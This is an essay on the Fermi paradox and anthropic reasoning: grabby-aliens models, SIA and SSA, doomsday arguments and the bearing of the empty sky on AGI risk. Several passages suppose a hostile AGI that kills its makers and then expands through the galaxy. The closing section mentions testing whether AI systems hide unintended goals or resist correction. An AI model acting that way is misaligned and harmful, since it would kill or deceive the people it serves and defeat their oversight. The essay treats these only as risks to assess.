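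They estimate *k* from today's date. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual for a civilisation with that chance. They can then treat the present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations start. The method works even if our descendants stay at home, just as a visitor to a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high she could jump, without jumping.

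For the speed, they use the empty sky. Their model implies that grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe. By the calculation with spheres, if they have filled 40% of places, the share of the remaining places with an empty sky is

$$0.6^{\,1/\beta^3 - 1}$$

If grabby aliens expand at a third of the speed of light, the chance that we would see none of them is about two in a million. It rises to 3% at half the speed of light, 50% at three-quarters and 83% at nine-tenths. Their territories would typically look much larger than the full moon, so we could hardly have overlooked them. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby aliens, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light. The "if" is needed because we would see the same empty sky if there were none.

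### Why humanity looks early

Hanson and colleagues' main evidence for grabby aliens is how early we seem to have appeared. Civilisations could have arisen long before ours, soon after the first planets formed, but we look very early compared with all those that could still arise. About 95% of stars last longer than the sun, and some last 2,000 times longer. If *n* is 6, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% should appear after today, unless *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

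Grabby aliens would remove this puzzle. If they will soon fill the universe, nobody can arise on an empty planet a trillion years from now, so the date when we arose looks ordinary. The table gives the middle half of the results for two choices of speed and *n*.

| | Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | Three-quarters of the speed of light, *n* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| When grabby civilisations start, in years after the Big Bang | 15.3–21.2 billion | 13.5–16.0 billion |
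| Time from their start until they meet another | 490 million–2.2 billion years | 190–880 million years |

By plausible estimates, each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Most of these galaxies are small, and the Milky Way counts as about a thousand of them. At the assumed density of galaxies, neighbouring civilisations are roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. If humanity's descendants became grabby, they would meet aliens in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

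A machine successor would fit the model well, but living settlers with the same habits would produce the same pattern.

### How many quiet civilisations for each loud one

The model estimates how common grabby civilisations are, but not how many others never become grabby. Let *R* be the number of civilisations at roughly our stage for each one that becomes grabby. Our date in cosmic history fixes the number of grabby civilisations, so a larger *R* means more quiet ones. Hanson and colleagues find that *R* has to be very large before we should expect to find any quiet civilisations. This assumes their middle estimate of *n*, expansion at nearly the speed of light, and quiet civilisations that stay active for a million years.

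| To expect one quiet civilisation | *R* must be more than about |
|---|---|
| active anywhere in the universe at a time we could now see | 1,000 |
| at any time in the history of our galaxy | 10,000 |
| active in our galaxy now | 10 million |

So someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of spreading through the universe should not expect to find neighbours. One author asked his Twitter followers about humanity's chances, and their median answer amounted to an *R* of about 2.5. With that value, the chance that our galaxy ever had another civilisation is about 1 in 4,000.

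The ratio 1/*R* is the chance that a civilisation leaves a lasting successor, multiplied by the chance that the successor expands visibly. If every civilisation develops AGI, AGI could largely determine *R*. If AGI usually leads to such expansion, whether by its makers or by machines that replaced them, *R* is close to 1 and quiet civilisations are almost as rare as loud ones. If AGI usually destroys both makers and machines, or leaves behind machines that do not expand, *R* is large and our galaxy may have had many civilisations.

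But if AGI stops every civilisation, the model no longer explains our early date, because there are no grabby civilisations to set a deadline. An *R* of 10,000 therefore requires AGI, or something else, to stop 9,999 civilisations in 10,000 and leave one to expand. A danger that follows from engineering facts common to every planet is hard to reconcile with that ratio, because it would probably leave no exceptions. Random accidents, or differences between civilisations, could more easily leave a few.

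AGI could also shorten the quiet stage. If civilisations stay active for 1,000 years instead of a million before they expand or die, *R* has to exceed ten billion for us to expect one in our galaxy now. The ten million civilisations that Garrett's optimistic values imply would require an *R* of about a hundred billion. Compared with values of *R* this large, it matters little whether AGI kills half its makers or 99% of them.

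### Models without hard steps

The physicist S. Jay Olson had modelled expanding civilisations in a series of papers from 2015 onwards. According to Hanson and colleagues, he also estimated their speed from the empty sky and their frequency from humanity's date. Kipping describes Olson's civilisations as turning some fraction of the matter they reach into radiation, at a chosen rate and after a chosen delay. The share of the universe that they have not reached by time *t* is

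$$g(t) = \exp\left[-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'\right]$$

Here *f*(*t'*) is the rate per unit volume at which expanding civilisations start at time *t'*, and *V*(*t'*, *t*) is the volume that a civilisation starting at *t'* would fill by time *t*. The integral is the expected number of civilisations that have reached a typical place by time *t*, so the formula gives the Poisson probability that none has. Olson had to specify how *f* changes over the history of the universe, whereas the hard-steps model uses a single power law.

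Kipping thinks both models contain assumptions that critics can attack too easily. He keeps only a constant starting rate, a speed and an earliest date, and he doesn't assume that the places machines take over look any different from outside. The earlier figure of one launch in every 240,000 galaxies comes from this model, and assumes that expansion began no sooner than 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. If it could begin at 4.5 billion years, one in a million galaxies would be enough. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would do, because the volume grows with the cube of the speed. (His galaxies are about the size of ours.)

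The universe also goes from mostly empty to mostly full over a narrow range of starting rates. In Kipping's formula, if a given rate fills half of the universe, ten times that rate fills 99.9% of it. We might therefore expect the universe to be either almost empty or almost full, rather than about half full.

How surprised we should be depends on how we reason about our own existence. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells us to reason as if we had been drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen class. If that class contains only young civilisations on untouched planets, then a universe that is 99.9% full predicts our situation as well as an empty one does. Kipping concludes that our existence alone then tells us very little about how many machines are out there. The self-indication assumption (SIA) instead favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like us they contain.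 If civilisations and expansions become more common together, the number of such observers is proportional to

$$\lambda e^{-K\lambda}$$

where *λ* is the starting rate and *K* is a constant. More civilisations arise as *λ* increases, but the machines leave less room for them. The two effects balance at *λ* = 1/*K*, when machines have filled 63% of the universe. SIA therefore favours a universe fairly close to the one Hanson and colleagues describe, without any help from hard steps.

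### Cook's replication

In 2022 Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model and tested it under several ways of reasoning about our existence. Under SIA, he was almost certain that grabby civilisations exist in the part of the universe that humanity could still affect. Under SSA, which he thought Hanson and colleagues had used implicitly, he was about 85% confident that there are none.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a large *n* is compatible with very long-lived planets. Cook compared two equally common kinds of planet, one habitable for 5 billion years and the other for 100 billion. With no deadline, the long-lived kind is 20 times more likely to produce a civilisation if *n* is 1, and 64 million times more likely if *n* is 6. We live on a short-lived planet, so Cook's calculation strongly favours an *n* of 1. If *n* is that low, humanity is not especially early, which leaves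 little for the grabby aliens hypothesis to explain.

Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this repeats his own point. Without a deadline, he argued, we have to believe either that hard steps are few or that long-lived planets are rarely habitable, and a deadline would make both beliefs unnecessary. He also objected to the starting assumptions in Cook's full model, which set the median of *n* at 0, 1 or 3 and the median of the longest habitable lifetime at about 10 billion years. Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years.

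Cook also tried a much wider range of lifetimes, with a median of 500 billion years. This still gave a 60% probability of less than one grabby civilisation in a volume the size of the observable universe. Hanson answered that a deadline requires many more than that, so those cases cannot test whether the deadline works.

Hanson is right that a deadline would explain why we appeared when we did. But uninhabitable planets around small stars would also explain it, without requiring aliens that nobody has seen. Hanson and colleagues resist this explanation because it assumes that intelligent life must follow a path much like ours, when it might also arise on ocean worlds, for example. Evidence about small stars could help settle the matter. Cook found that if we were certain their planets could support advanced life, even SSA would favour grabby aliens.

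### If there were no hard steps

Mills and colleagues challenge an earlier part of the model. Carter started from the coincidence that humanity appeared roughly halfway through the sun's life, although evolution and the burning of a star seem unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much sooner. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so the rare successes come fairly late. He allowed for only one or two hard steps because he thought life on Earth had another five billion years. Later estimates cut this to between one and two billion, and the preferred number of steps rose.

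Mills and colleagues reply that geological change determined when humans evolved, because each step had to wait for the right conditions on Earth. They also give an example of how a step can look unique when it is not. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts only once, more than a billion years ago. But the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately about 100 million years ago, and only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know that this had happened twice.

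If this is correct, a planet that lasts ten times as long is not a million times more likely to produce a civilisation. Humanity then looks much less early, and the main argument for grabby aliens is much weaker. But the Fermi paradox may become harder to resolve. If suitable planets produce civilisations fairly predictably after four or five billion years, many should have done so before Earth. By Kipping's calculation, even a tiny share of those civilisations could have filled the universe, so something would have to stop nearly all of them from expanding.

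### Which results need high speed

The explanation of our early date works at any expansion speed. If expansion is half as fast, grabby civilisations start half as far apart, but they still appear at the same dates, fill the same share of the universe and meet after the same time. Fast expansion is needed only to explain why we don't see them.

Slow grabby civilisations could still exist if their territories looked almost the same as the rest of the universe. Hanson and colleagues predict that astronomers would then find long circular arcs in the sky at the territories' edges. The quiet probes described in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* would leave no visible frontier, but they would have to stop new civilisations from arising to set a deadline for when one like ours could appear. If they leave living planets alone, as Ivliev expects, they don't help explain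 why we appeared when we did.

Slow expansion would also improve the chances of finding quiet civilisations. If grabby civilisations expanded at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have to be a thousand times more common to fill the same share of the universe. *R* would then need to be about 10, instead of 10,000, for us to expect another civilisation at some time in our galaxy's history, and about 100,000, instead of ten million, for us to expect one that is active now.

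## What the silence implies about humanity's own risk from AGI

If life almost never begins, the sky will be empty whatever AGI does to the civilisations that build it, so the silence is almost no evidence about our own future. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that current science leaves a good chance that life is that rare. They think the paradox comes mostly from treating guesses as measurements.

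### Ranges instead of single guesses

People usually put one best guess for each factor into the Drake equation and multiply. Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how badly this can mislead. Suppose nine factors determine the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and we know only that each one lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>.

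But if we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases. The average is still 100 civilisations, but half of the draws give fewer than about nine, because a few low factors can make the product tiny.

They then apply this to the Drake equation in two ways. First, they combine published estimates at random, such as one author's rate of star formation with another's odds of intelligence. The median result is 100 detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but 30% of the combinations give less than one.

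Second, they choose their own ranges. Most factors vary by between ten and a thousand times, and *L* runs from 100 years to ten billion. The chance that life begins on a habitable planet has a far wider range. In their model, life starts on average *a* times per planet, so the chance that it starts at least once is

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-a}$$

The median of *a* is 1, and its standard deviation is 50 powers of ten. The paper defends this spread by pointing out that nobody knows how lifeless chemicals became something that could evolve, how much of a planet was suitable for it, or how quickly it happens.

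With these ranges, the mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The first row of the table gives the chance that we are alone before we take the silence into account, and the other rows show how that chance changes with different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
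| No civilisations around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisations using most of a galaxy's light | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The figure in the last row is so high because it is based on the assumption that civilisations tend to settle the galaxy, which is disputed. But even with the figure in the first row, an empty sky is unsurprising.

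The more uncertain a factor is, the more the silence lowers its estimate. Depending on the evidence, the median for *f<sub>l</sub>*, the fraction of suitable planets where life arises, falls by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>. The median for *L*, how long a civilization remains detectable, falls by at most about half. Sandberg and colleagues therefore conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, and that the paradox is no good reason to be pessimistic about human survival.

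### Whether life could really be that rare

The main criticism of these probabilities is that they depend on the range for *f<sub>l</sub>*, which little evidence supports. That range puts about half its weight on life starting on most suitable planets and about 40% on life starting on fewer than one in ten trillion.

Part of the case for such low values is that a large protein would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to find its shape by random search. But the first living things may have been much simpler, and may have had help from undiscovered chemistry. Also, *f<sub>l</sub>* can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so widening its range tends to make life look rarer, even when the extra uncertainty is about whether life has more ways to begin.

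Suppose we spread *f<sub>l</sub>* evenly across the powers of ten from one in 100,000 to 1 and keep the other ranges unchanged. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls only to about 38%, but the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 38% to zero. The original 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe therefore depends on including values of *f<sub>l</sub>* below one in 100,000.

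Improbable early steps are hard to rule out, though. Life seems to have begun early on Earth, but intelligence then took about four billion years to evolve, so a planet where life began late would probably not have had observers in time. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion about where the improbable step lies holds unless the uncertainty about the early steps shrinks below about seven powers of ten. Fifty powers of ten may be too much uncertainty, but I doubt that anyone understands the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence well enough to justify less than seven.

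*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that the silence can't be strong evidence for a late filter if there was a substantial chance of a large early one. If we give 38% credence to being alone because of the early steps, the chance of an empty sky is at least 38%, however safe the later steps are. The silence can therefore multiply the odds of a late filter by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who started with 10% credence in a nearly inescapable late filter would end up with no more than about 23%.

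### Why life on Mars would be bad news

That limit would rise if we learned that the early steps were easy. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes for this reason that the search for extraterrestrial life finds nothing. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit," he writes of Mars. Like Hanson, he thinks that life there would mean more of the filter lies ahead of us. As Reason's *No ETs Is Good News for Humanity's Future?* summarises the argument, if life began independently on two planets of one star, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy.

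If such a discovery reduced our credence in a sufficient early filter from 38% to 5%, the silence could multiply the odds of a late filter by up to 20 instead of 2.6. Someone who initially gave a late filter a 10% probability could then end up at 69%.

But Martian microbes alone would probably not have such a large effect. They would count only if they were unrelated to life on Earth, since rocks thrown up by impacts might have carried microbes from one planet to the other. Even then, they would be evidence only about the first steps. Complex cells or intelligence could still be extremely rare, so fossils of complex animals would be much worse news.

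The discovery would not point to AGI in particular either. If the early steps are easy, civilisations die without leaving machines, stay at home, or spread without our noticing, and only the first is necessarily a catastrophe.

### Two ways to reason about our own existence

We have not yet treated our own existence as evidence about how common civilisations are. It is strong evidence under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like us. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with four planets. If the filter is early, only one of them has life, and if it is late, all four do. Someone who exists only if their own planet has life had a one in four chance of existing if the filter is early, and was certain to exist if it is late. Under SIA, their existence therefore multiplies the odds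 of a late filter over an early one by four.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the result depends on the reference class, the group of observers from which we imagine ourselves being drawn. If that class contains only civilisations at humanity's stage, the result depends on the share of them that would see an empty sky, not on how many there are.

The two rules can lead to very different forecasts. Take two hypotheses that seem equally likely before we consider the sky:

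- **Hypothesis A:** we are the only civilisation at our stage, and we have a 50% chance of lasting, visible success.
- **Hypothesis B:** there are 1,000 such civilisations, and each has a 0.1% chance.

Under A, there is nobody else to see, so the sky is certain to be silent. Under B, all 999 others must have failed, and the chance of that is

$$0.999^{999} \approx 0.37$$

With the narrow version of SSA, the odds are therefore 1 to 0.37, which puts 27% on B. Our own chance of success is then

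$$0.73 \times 50\% + 0.27 \times 0.1\% \approx 37\%$$

SIA multiplies the weight of B by 1,000 because B contains 1,000 times as many civilisations like ours. The odds become about 370 to 1 in favour of B, which gives B a probability of 99.7% and reduces our chance of success to about 0.2%.

Before we looked at the sky, our average chance was 25%. Under the narrow version of SSA, the silence raises that chance because it suggests that few civilisations have tried and failed. The silence on its own would raise our chance under SIA too, but counting observers makes SIA pessimistic overall.

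SSA also gives a gloomy result if we choose a wider reference class. Suppose we include everyone in a civilisation that has spread, and that such a civilisation has a million times as many observers as a young one. If humanity succeeds, hardly anyone in the class lives as early as we do, so under hypothesis A, our being this early would reduce our chance of success from 50% to about one in a million. This is the doomsday argument, and it doesn't require a filter. *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* notes that SIA avoids it, because the extra observers in the successful future also make that future more likely in the first place.

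### Which endings become more likely

The name "lasting, visible success" is misleading for anyone worried about AGI, because it includes a hostile machine successor that kills its makers and then spreads. As Lewis argued, we should be able to see such machines. Suppose half of all visible successes are hostile successors. The table shows what happens to each ending in the example.

| | Before considering the sky | SSA with a narrow class | SIA |
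|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in hypothesis B | 50% | 27% | 99.7% |
| The makers spread, or machines that serve them do | 12.5% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Hostile machines spread | 12.5% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Nobody spreads visibly | 75% | 63% | 99.8% |

Under SIA, the chance that humanity takes over the galaxy falls about a hundredfold, and so does the chance that hostile machines from Earth do. We should instead expect an outcome in which nothing from Earth visibly spreads through the galaxy. That could be a pandemic before AGI, a hostile AGI that breaks down after killing its makers, or a peaceful civilisation that never leaves home.

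Under the narrow version of SSA, the silence makes a hostile, expanding AGI more likely than it seemed before, because it favours an early filter, and if the filter is early, someone from Earth will probably spread. The usual worry about AGI, that a very capable system takes control and keeps expanding, therefore fits better with an early filter than with a late one.

### Grace's doomsday argument

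*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) applies SIA to the Great Filter as a whole by comparing possible worlds in which the filter acts at different stages. Suppose that one planet in a million eventually produces a civilisation that spreads. If the filter acts before life begins, only one planet in a million reaches our stage, but if it acts after our stage, every planet may get that far. SIA therefore multiplies the odds of the second world relative to the first by a million, so even someone who began almost certain that the filter was early should expect it to be late.

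Katja Grace's thesis argues that SIA and SSA broadly agree that the future steps of the filter are larger than we would otherwise think, according to *Katja Grace*, a short profile from the Lifeboat Foundation. The narrow version of SSA in the example above doesn't give this result, so the agreement depends on which observers are in the reference class.

Stuart Armstrong at first saw no flaw in the argument, but he changed his mind in *SIA won't doom you*. He objects that any inference about the Great Filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. In a very young galaxy, the sky would be empty even without a filter, because nobody would have had time to spread. Civilisations that spread also leave less room for others to arise later, so we have to count only those that reach our stage at about our date and still find their surroundings empty, rather than all that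 ever reach it.

### Olson and Ord's version

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, include the date and still reach a pessimistic result. They use Olson's model of expanding civilisations. Let *γ* be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, *Q* the chance that one of them goes on to expand, and *β* the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. (They write *Q* and *β* as *q* and *v*, but both letters already have other meanings here.) The number of young civilisations that find themselves in empty space at our date is proportional to

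$$\gamma\, e^{-\gamma Q \beta^3 S}$$

The exponential is the share of space that nobody has taken, and *S* is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. Nobody knows *γ* even roughly, so they treat every power of ten across a very wide range as equally likely. Averaging over that range gives

$$\int \gamma\, e^{-\gamma Q \beta^3 S}\, \frac{d\gamma}{\gamma} \approx \frac{1}{Q \beta^3 S}$$

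Under SIA, we should therefore divide our original credence in each value of *Q* by *Q* and in each speed by *β*<sup>3</sup>, then rescale each set of credences to total 100%. If civilisations are half as likely to expand, the universe has room for twice as many young civilisations. *S* drops out when we rescale, so the result no longer depends on our date.

If we start with equal credence in a *Q* of 50% and a *Q* of 0.1%, this puts 99.8% of our credence on the lower value. Our chance of expanding is then 0.2%, as in the earlier example, but here we assumed no link between how common civilisations are and how often they succeed.

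The calculation replaces the ordinary average of *Q* with its harmonic mean, which very small values dominate. Someone who is 99% sure that *Q* is 50%, but sees a 1% chance that it is one in a million, would have to put humanity's chance at about 0.01%, almost entirely because of that 1% possibility.

We might expect a careful search of the sky to correct this pessimism, but Olson and Ord show that it can't. Let *F* be the share of visible expanding civilisations that a survey would detect. If the survey finds none, the weight becomes

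$$\frac{1}{Q\,[\beta^3 + F(1-\beta^3)]}$$

A survey can provide evidence only about civilisations that expand, and their number still depends on *γ* multiplied by *Q*. It therefore cannot distinguish a universe with many civilisations that rarely expand from one with few that often do. We could return to our original estimate of *Q* only if humanity started expanding, and by then the estimate would come too late to guide us.

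The survey does affect our estimate of the speed. If we start with equal credence in 10% and 90% of the speed of light, SIA puts 99.9% on the slower speed before any search. A perfect survey that finds nobody (*F* = 1) cancels this shift completely.

Olson and Ord see the speed as a way to test SIA soon. They mention Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send a spacecraft at a fifth of the speed of light. If such speeds prove practical and much higher ones look feasible, they say, then SIA's prediction was bad, and we should also distrust its pessimistic conclusion about survival.

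But the test works only if existing surveys would have missed most expanding civilisations, and whether they would have is left open. If the surveys would have caught half of them (*F* = 0.5), the credence in the slower speed falls from 99.9% to 63%, which is barely a prediction, while the pessimism about *Q* does not weaken.

They also divide *Q* into several independent chances, such as the chance of surviving until starflight is possible and the chance of expanding after that. Each chance falls in the same way, so we can't assume that the other civilisations all survive and stay on their home planets. AGI is more complicated, because hostile machines can expand too. If they are always as likely to expand as their makers would have been, the chance that AGI destroys its makers has no effect on *Q*, and SIA gives us no reason to change our estimate of that chance.

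### Finnveden's estimates

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, uses similar reasoning to estimate how many civilisations exist. He calculates that about 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> Earth-like planets were close enough and old enough for a civilisation from one of them, travelling at 80% of the speed of light, to have reached us by now. None did, so only a tiny fraction of planets can produce civilisations that spread between galaxies. SIA raises the estimate of that fraction towards the largest value that still leaves a reasonable chance of an empty galaxy. His median estimate is about 4 in 10<sup>17</sup>, at which we should have expected about 0.7 civilisations to have reached us.

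If this is right, other civilisations will already have settled 95% of the galaxies we could ever reach by the time anyone from Earth gets there. They would eventually have taken most of the remaining 5% too.

Finnveden recognises that SIA strongly favours a late filter, but sets this aside by assuming that each civilisation has at least a one in 10,000 chance of spreading between galaxies. He spreads his credence evenly across the powers of ten from that minimum up to 1, which gives an average chance of 11%. A commenter considered this too pessimistic. Under Olson and Ord's rule, SIA would reduce the 11% to about 0.09%. If the range went down to one in 100 million, the result would be about one in five million. The forecast for humanity therefore depends mostly on the lowest chance we are willing to consider, and we have very little evidence about that.

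He sets the late filter aside for a practical reason. He prefers anthropic decision theory, in which the number of observers like us changes how much our decisions matter, because everyone in the same situation will choose as we do, but doesn't change what we should believe. If civilisations almost never spread, many of them face our choices but each can achieve very little, whereas if they often spread, there are few of them and each can achieve a lot.

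These effects roughly cancel. In the earlier example, hypothesis A has one civilisation with a 50% chance of succeeding, and hypothesis B has 1,000 with a 0.1% chance each, so the expected number of successes is 0.5 under A and 1 under B. People who want to do as much good as possible across the whole universe can therefore plan much as they would without SIA. The argument is less comforting to people who care mainly about those alive today.

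### Reasons to distrust the pessimism

The standard objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. They plan an experiment to decide between the theories, and the philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely. Most people think the philosopher has made a mistake, but rejecting SIA leaves us with SSA's arbitrary choice of reference class, or with another rule that has its own odd results.

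*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* accepts this kind of reasoning and applies it to the idea that life can travel between stars on its own, for instance inside rocks. A universe where this happens might have a billion times as many civilisations as one where it doesn't, so we probably live in such a universe. Life should then be common in our galaxy even if it hardly ever begins, which makes the paradox harder to resolve and a late filter more likely.

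But SIA may undermine the doomsday argument built on it. A civilisation that spreads could have enough computing power to simulate huge numbers of young civilisations, whose inhabitants would have experiences like ours. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* claims that SIA no longer favours a late filter once these simulations are taken into account.

If each successful civilisation simulates a million young ones, all under silent skies, then there are on average about half a million civilisations like ours under hypothesis A and about a million under hypothesis B. This lowers the odds in favour of B from about 370:1 to only 2:1. But we would almost certainly be in a simulation, and our silent sky would be evidence only of what somebody had chosen to simulate.

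### Early filter or difficult AI

Armstrong also makes a much simpler argument in *The Great Filter is early or AI is hard*. He reasons that an AI could easily colonise the universe once built, so the filter must act before civilisations develop AI. If AI is easy, we could have built it already or may be about to, so the filter must be behind us.

If civilisations usually got as far as building AGI, we should see the results, whether or not the civilisations survived. We don't, so they probably seldom get that far. Progress towards AGI is therefore some comfort, because the closer humanity gets, the less time is left for something to stop it first. But this is reassuring only about the Great Filter. Even if the filter is behind us, an AGI could still kill everyone on Earth and then fill the galaxy.

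Readers found several gaps in the argument. One suggested that species tend to die just before they can build AI. Another replied that civilisations would probably invent things in different orders, so the deadly technology would have to come just before AI on every planet. Like war and pandemics, such a technology would also have to destroy nearly every civilisation in the short time before its machines could maintain themselves.

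Others proposed that AI might not want to expand, perhaps because its makers had limited the resources it could use. Another reader made a more general criticism of Armstrong's claim that AI could easily colonise the universe. The claim may be our best guess, but if there is a Great Filter, something surprising happens somewhere, and our guess about starflight could be wrong. This seems right to me, although small, slow probes need so little energy that they could still be feasible even if our estimate is far too low.

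### AGI's share of the risk and its size

People who ask whether the silence makes AGI look more or less dangerous may mean AGI's share of the total risk or the size of the AGI risk itself, and the two can change differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that war or a pandemic ends civilisation before AGI, and a 20% chance that AGI destroys humanity if we get that far. The risk from AGI is then 18%, about two-thirds of the total risk of 28%.

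Suppose that some discovery, such as complex fossils on Mars, makes us raise the first figure to 40%. The risk from AGI then falls to 12%, less than a quarter of the total risk. But AGI is no safer, because humanity would still have a 20% chance of dying if it built AGI. AGI's share of the total might matter to someone dividing money between different dangers, but developers deciding whether a system is safe to build need to know the 20% figure.

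Observations of the sky give us hardly any information about *d*, the chance that AGI destroys its makers. At most, they constrain the chance that a civilisation leaves a lasting successor. If we ignore other dangers, that chance is (1 − *d*) + *d* × *m*, where *m* is the chance that the machines last after destroying their makers. If AGI destroys 10% of its makers and the machines never last, 90% of civilisations leave a successor. If it destroys 99% and the machines last 90% of the time, the figure is again about 90%. Astronomers would see about the same number of expanding civilisations in both cases, although AGI would be almost ten times as deadly in the second.

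We have to study AI systems to find out which case we are in. Researchers can test whether a system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, whether it hides this from them, and whether they can correct it. They can also examine how close machines are to running mines, power stations and chip factories without people.

Even modest results from testing AI systems could be stronger evidence about our risk from AGI than the silence is. Without SIA, we found that the silence could multiply the odds of a late filter by at most 2.6. If a dangerous system is ten times as likely as a safe one to fail a certain test, a single failure multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by ten.

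SIA would be much harder to outweigh, but direct evidence could still do it. In the two-hypothesis example, SIA favours B by about 370 to 1. A lasting, visible human presence among the stars would be 500 times as likely under A as under B, so observing one would lower our credence in B from 99.7% to about 42%. We could not make the same update from an expanding AGI that had killed us, although it would be equally good evidence against B.
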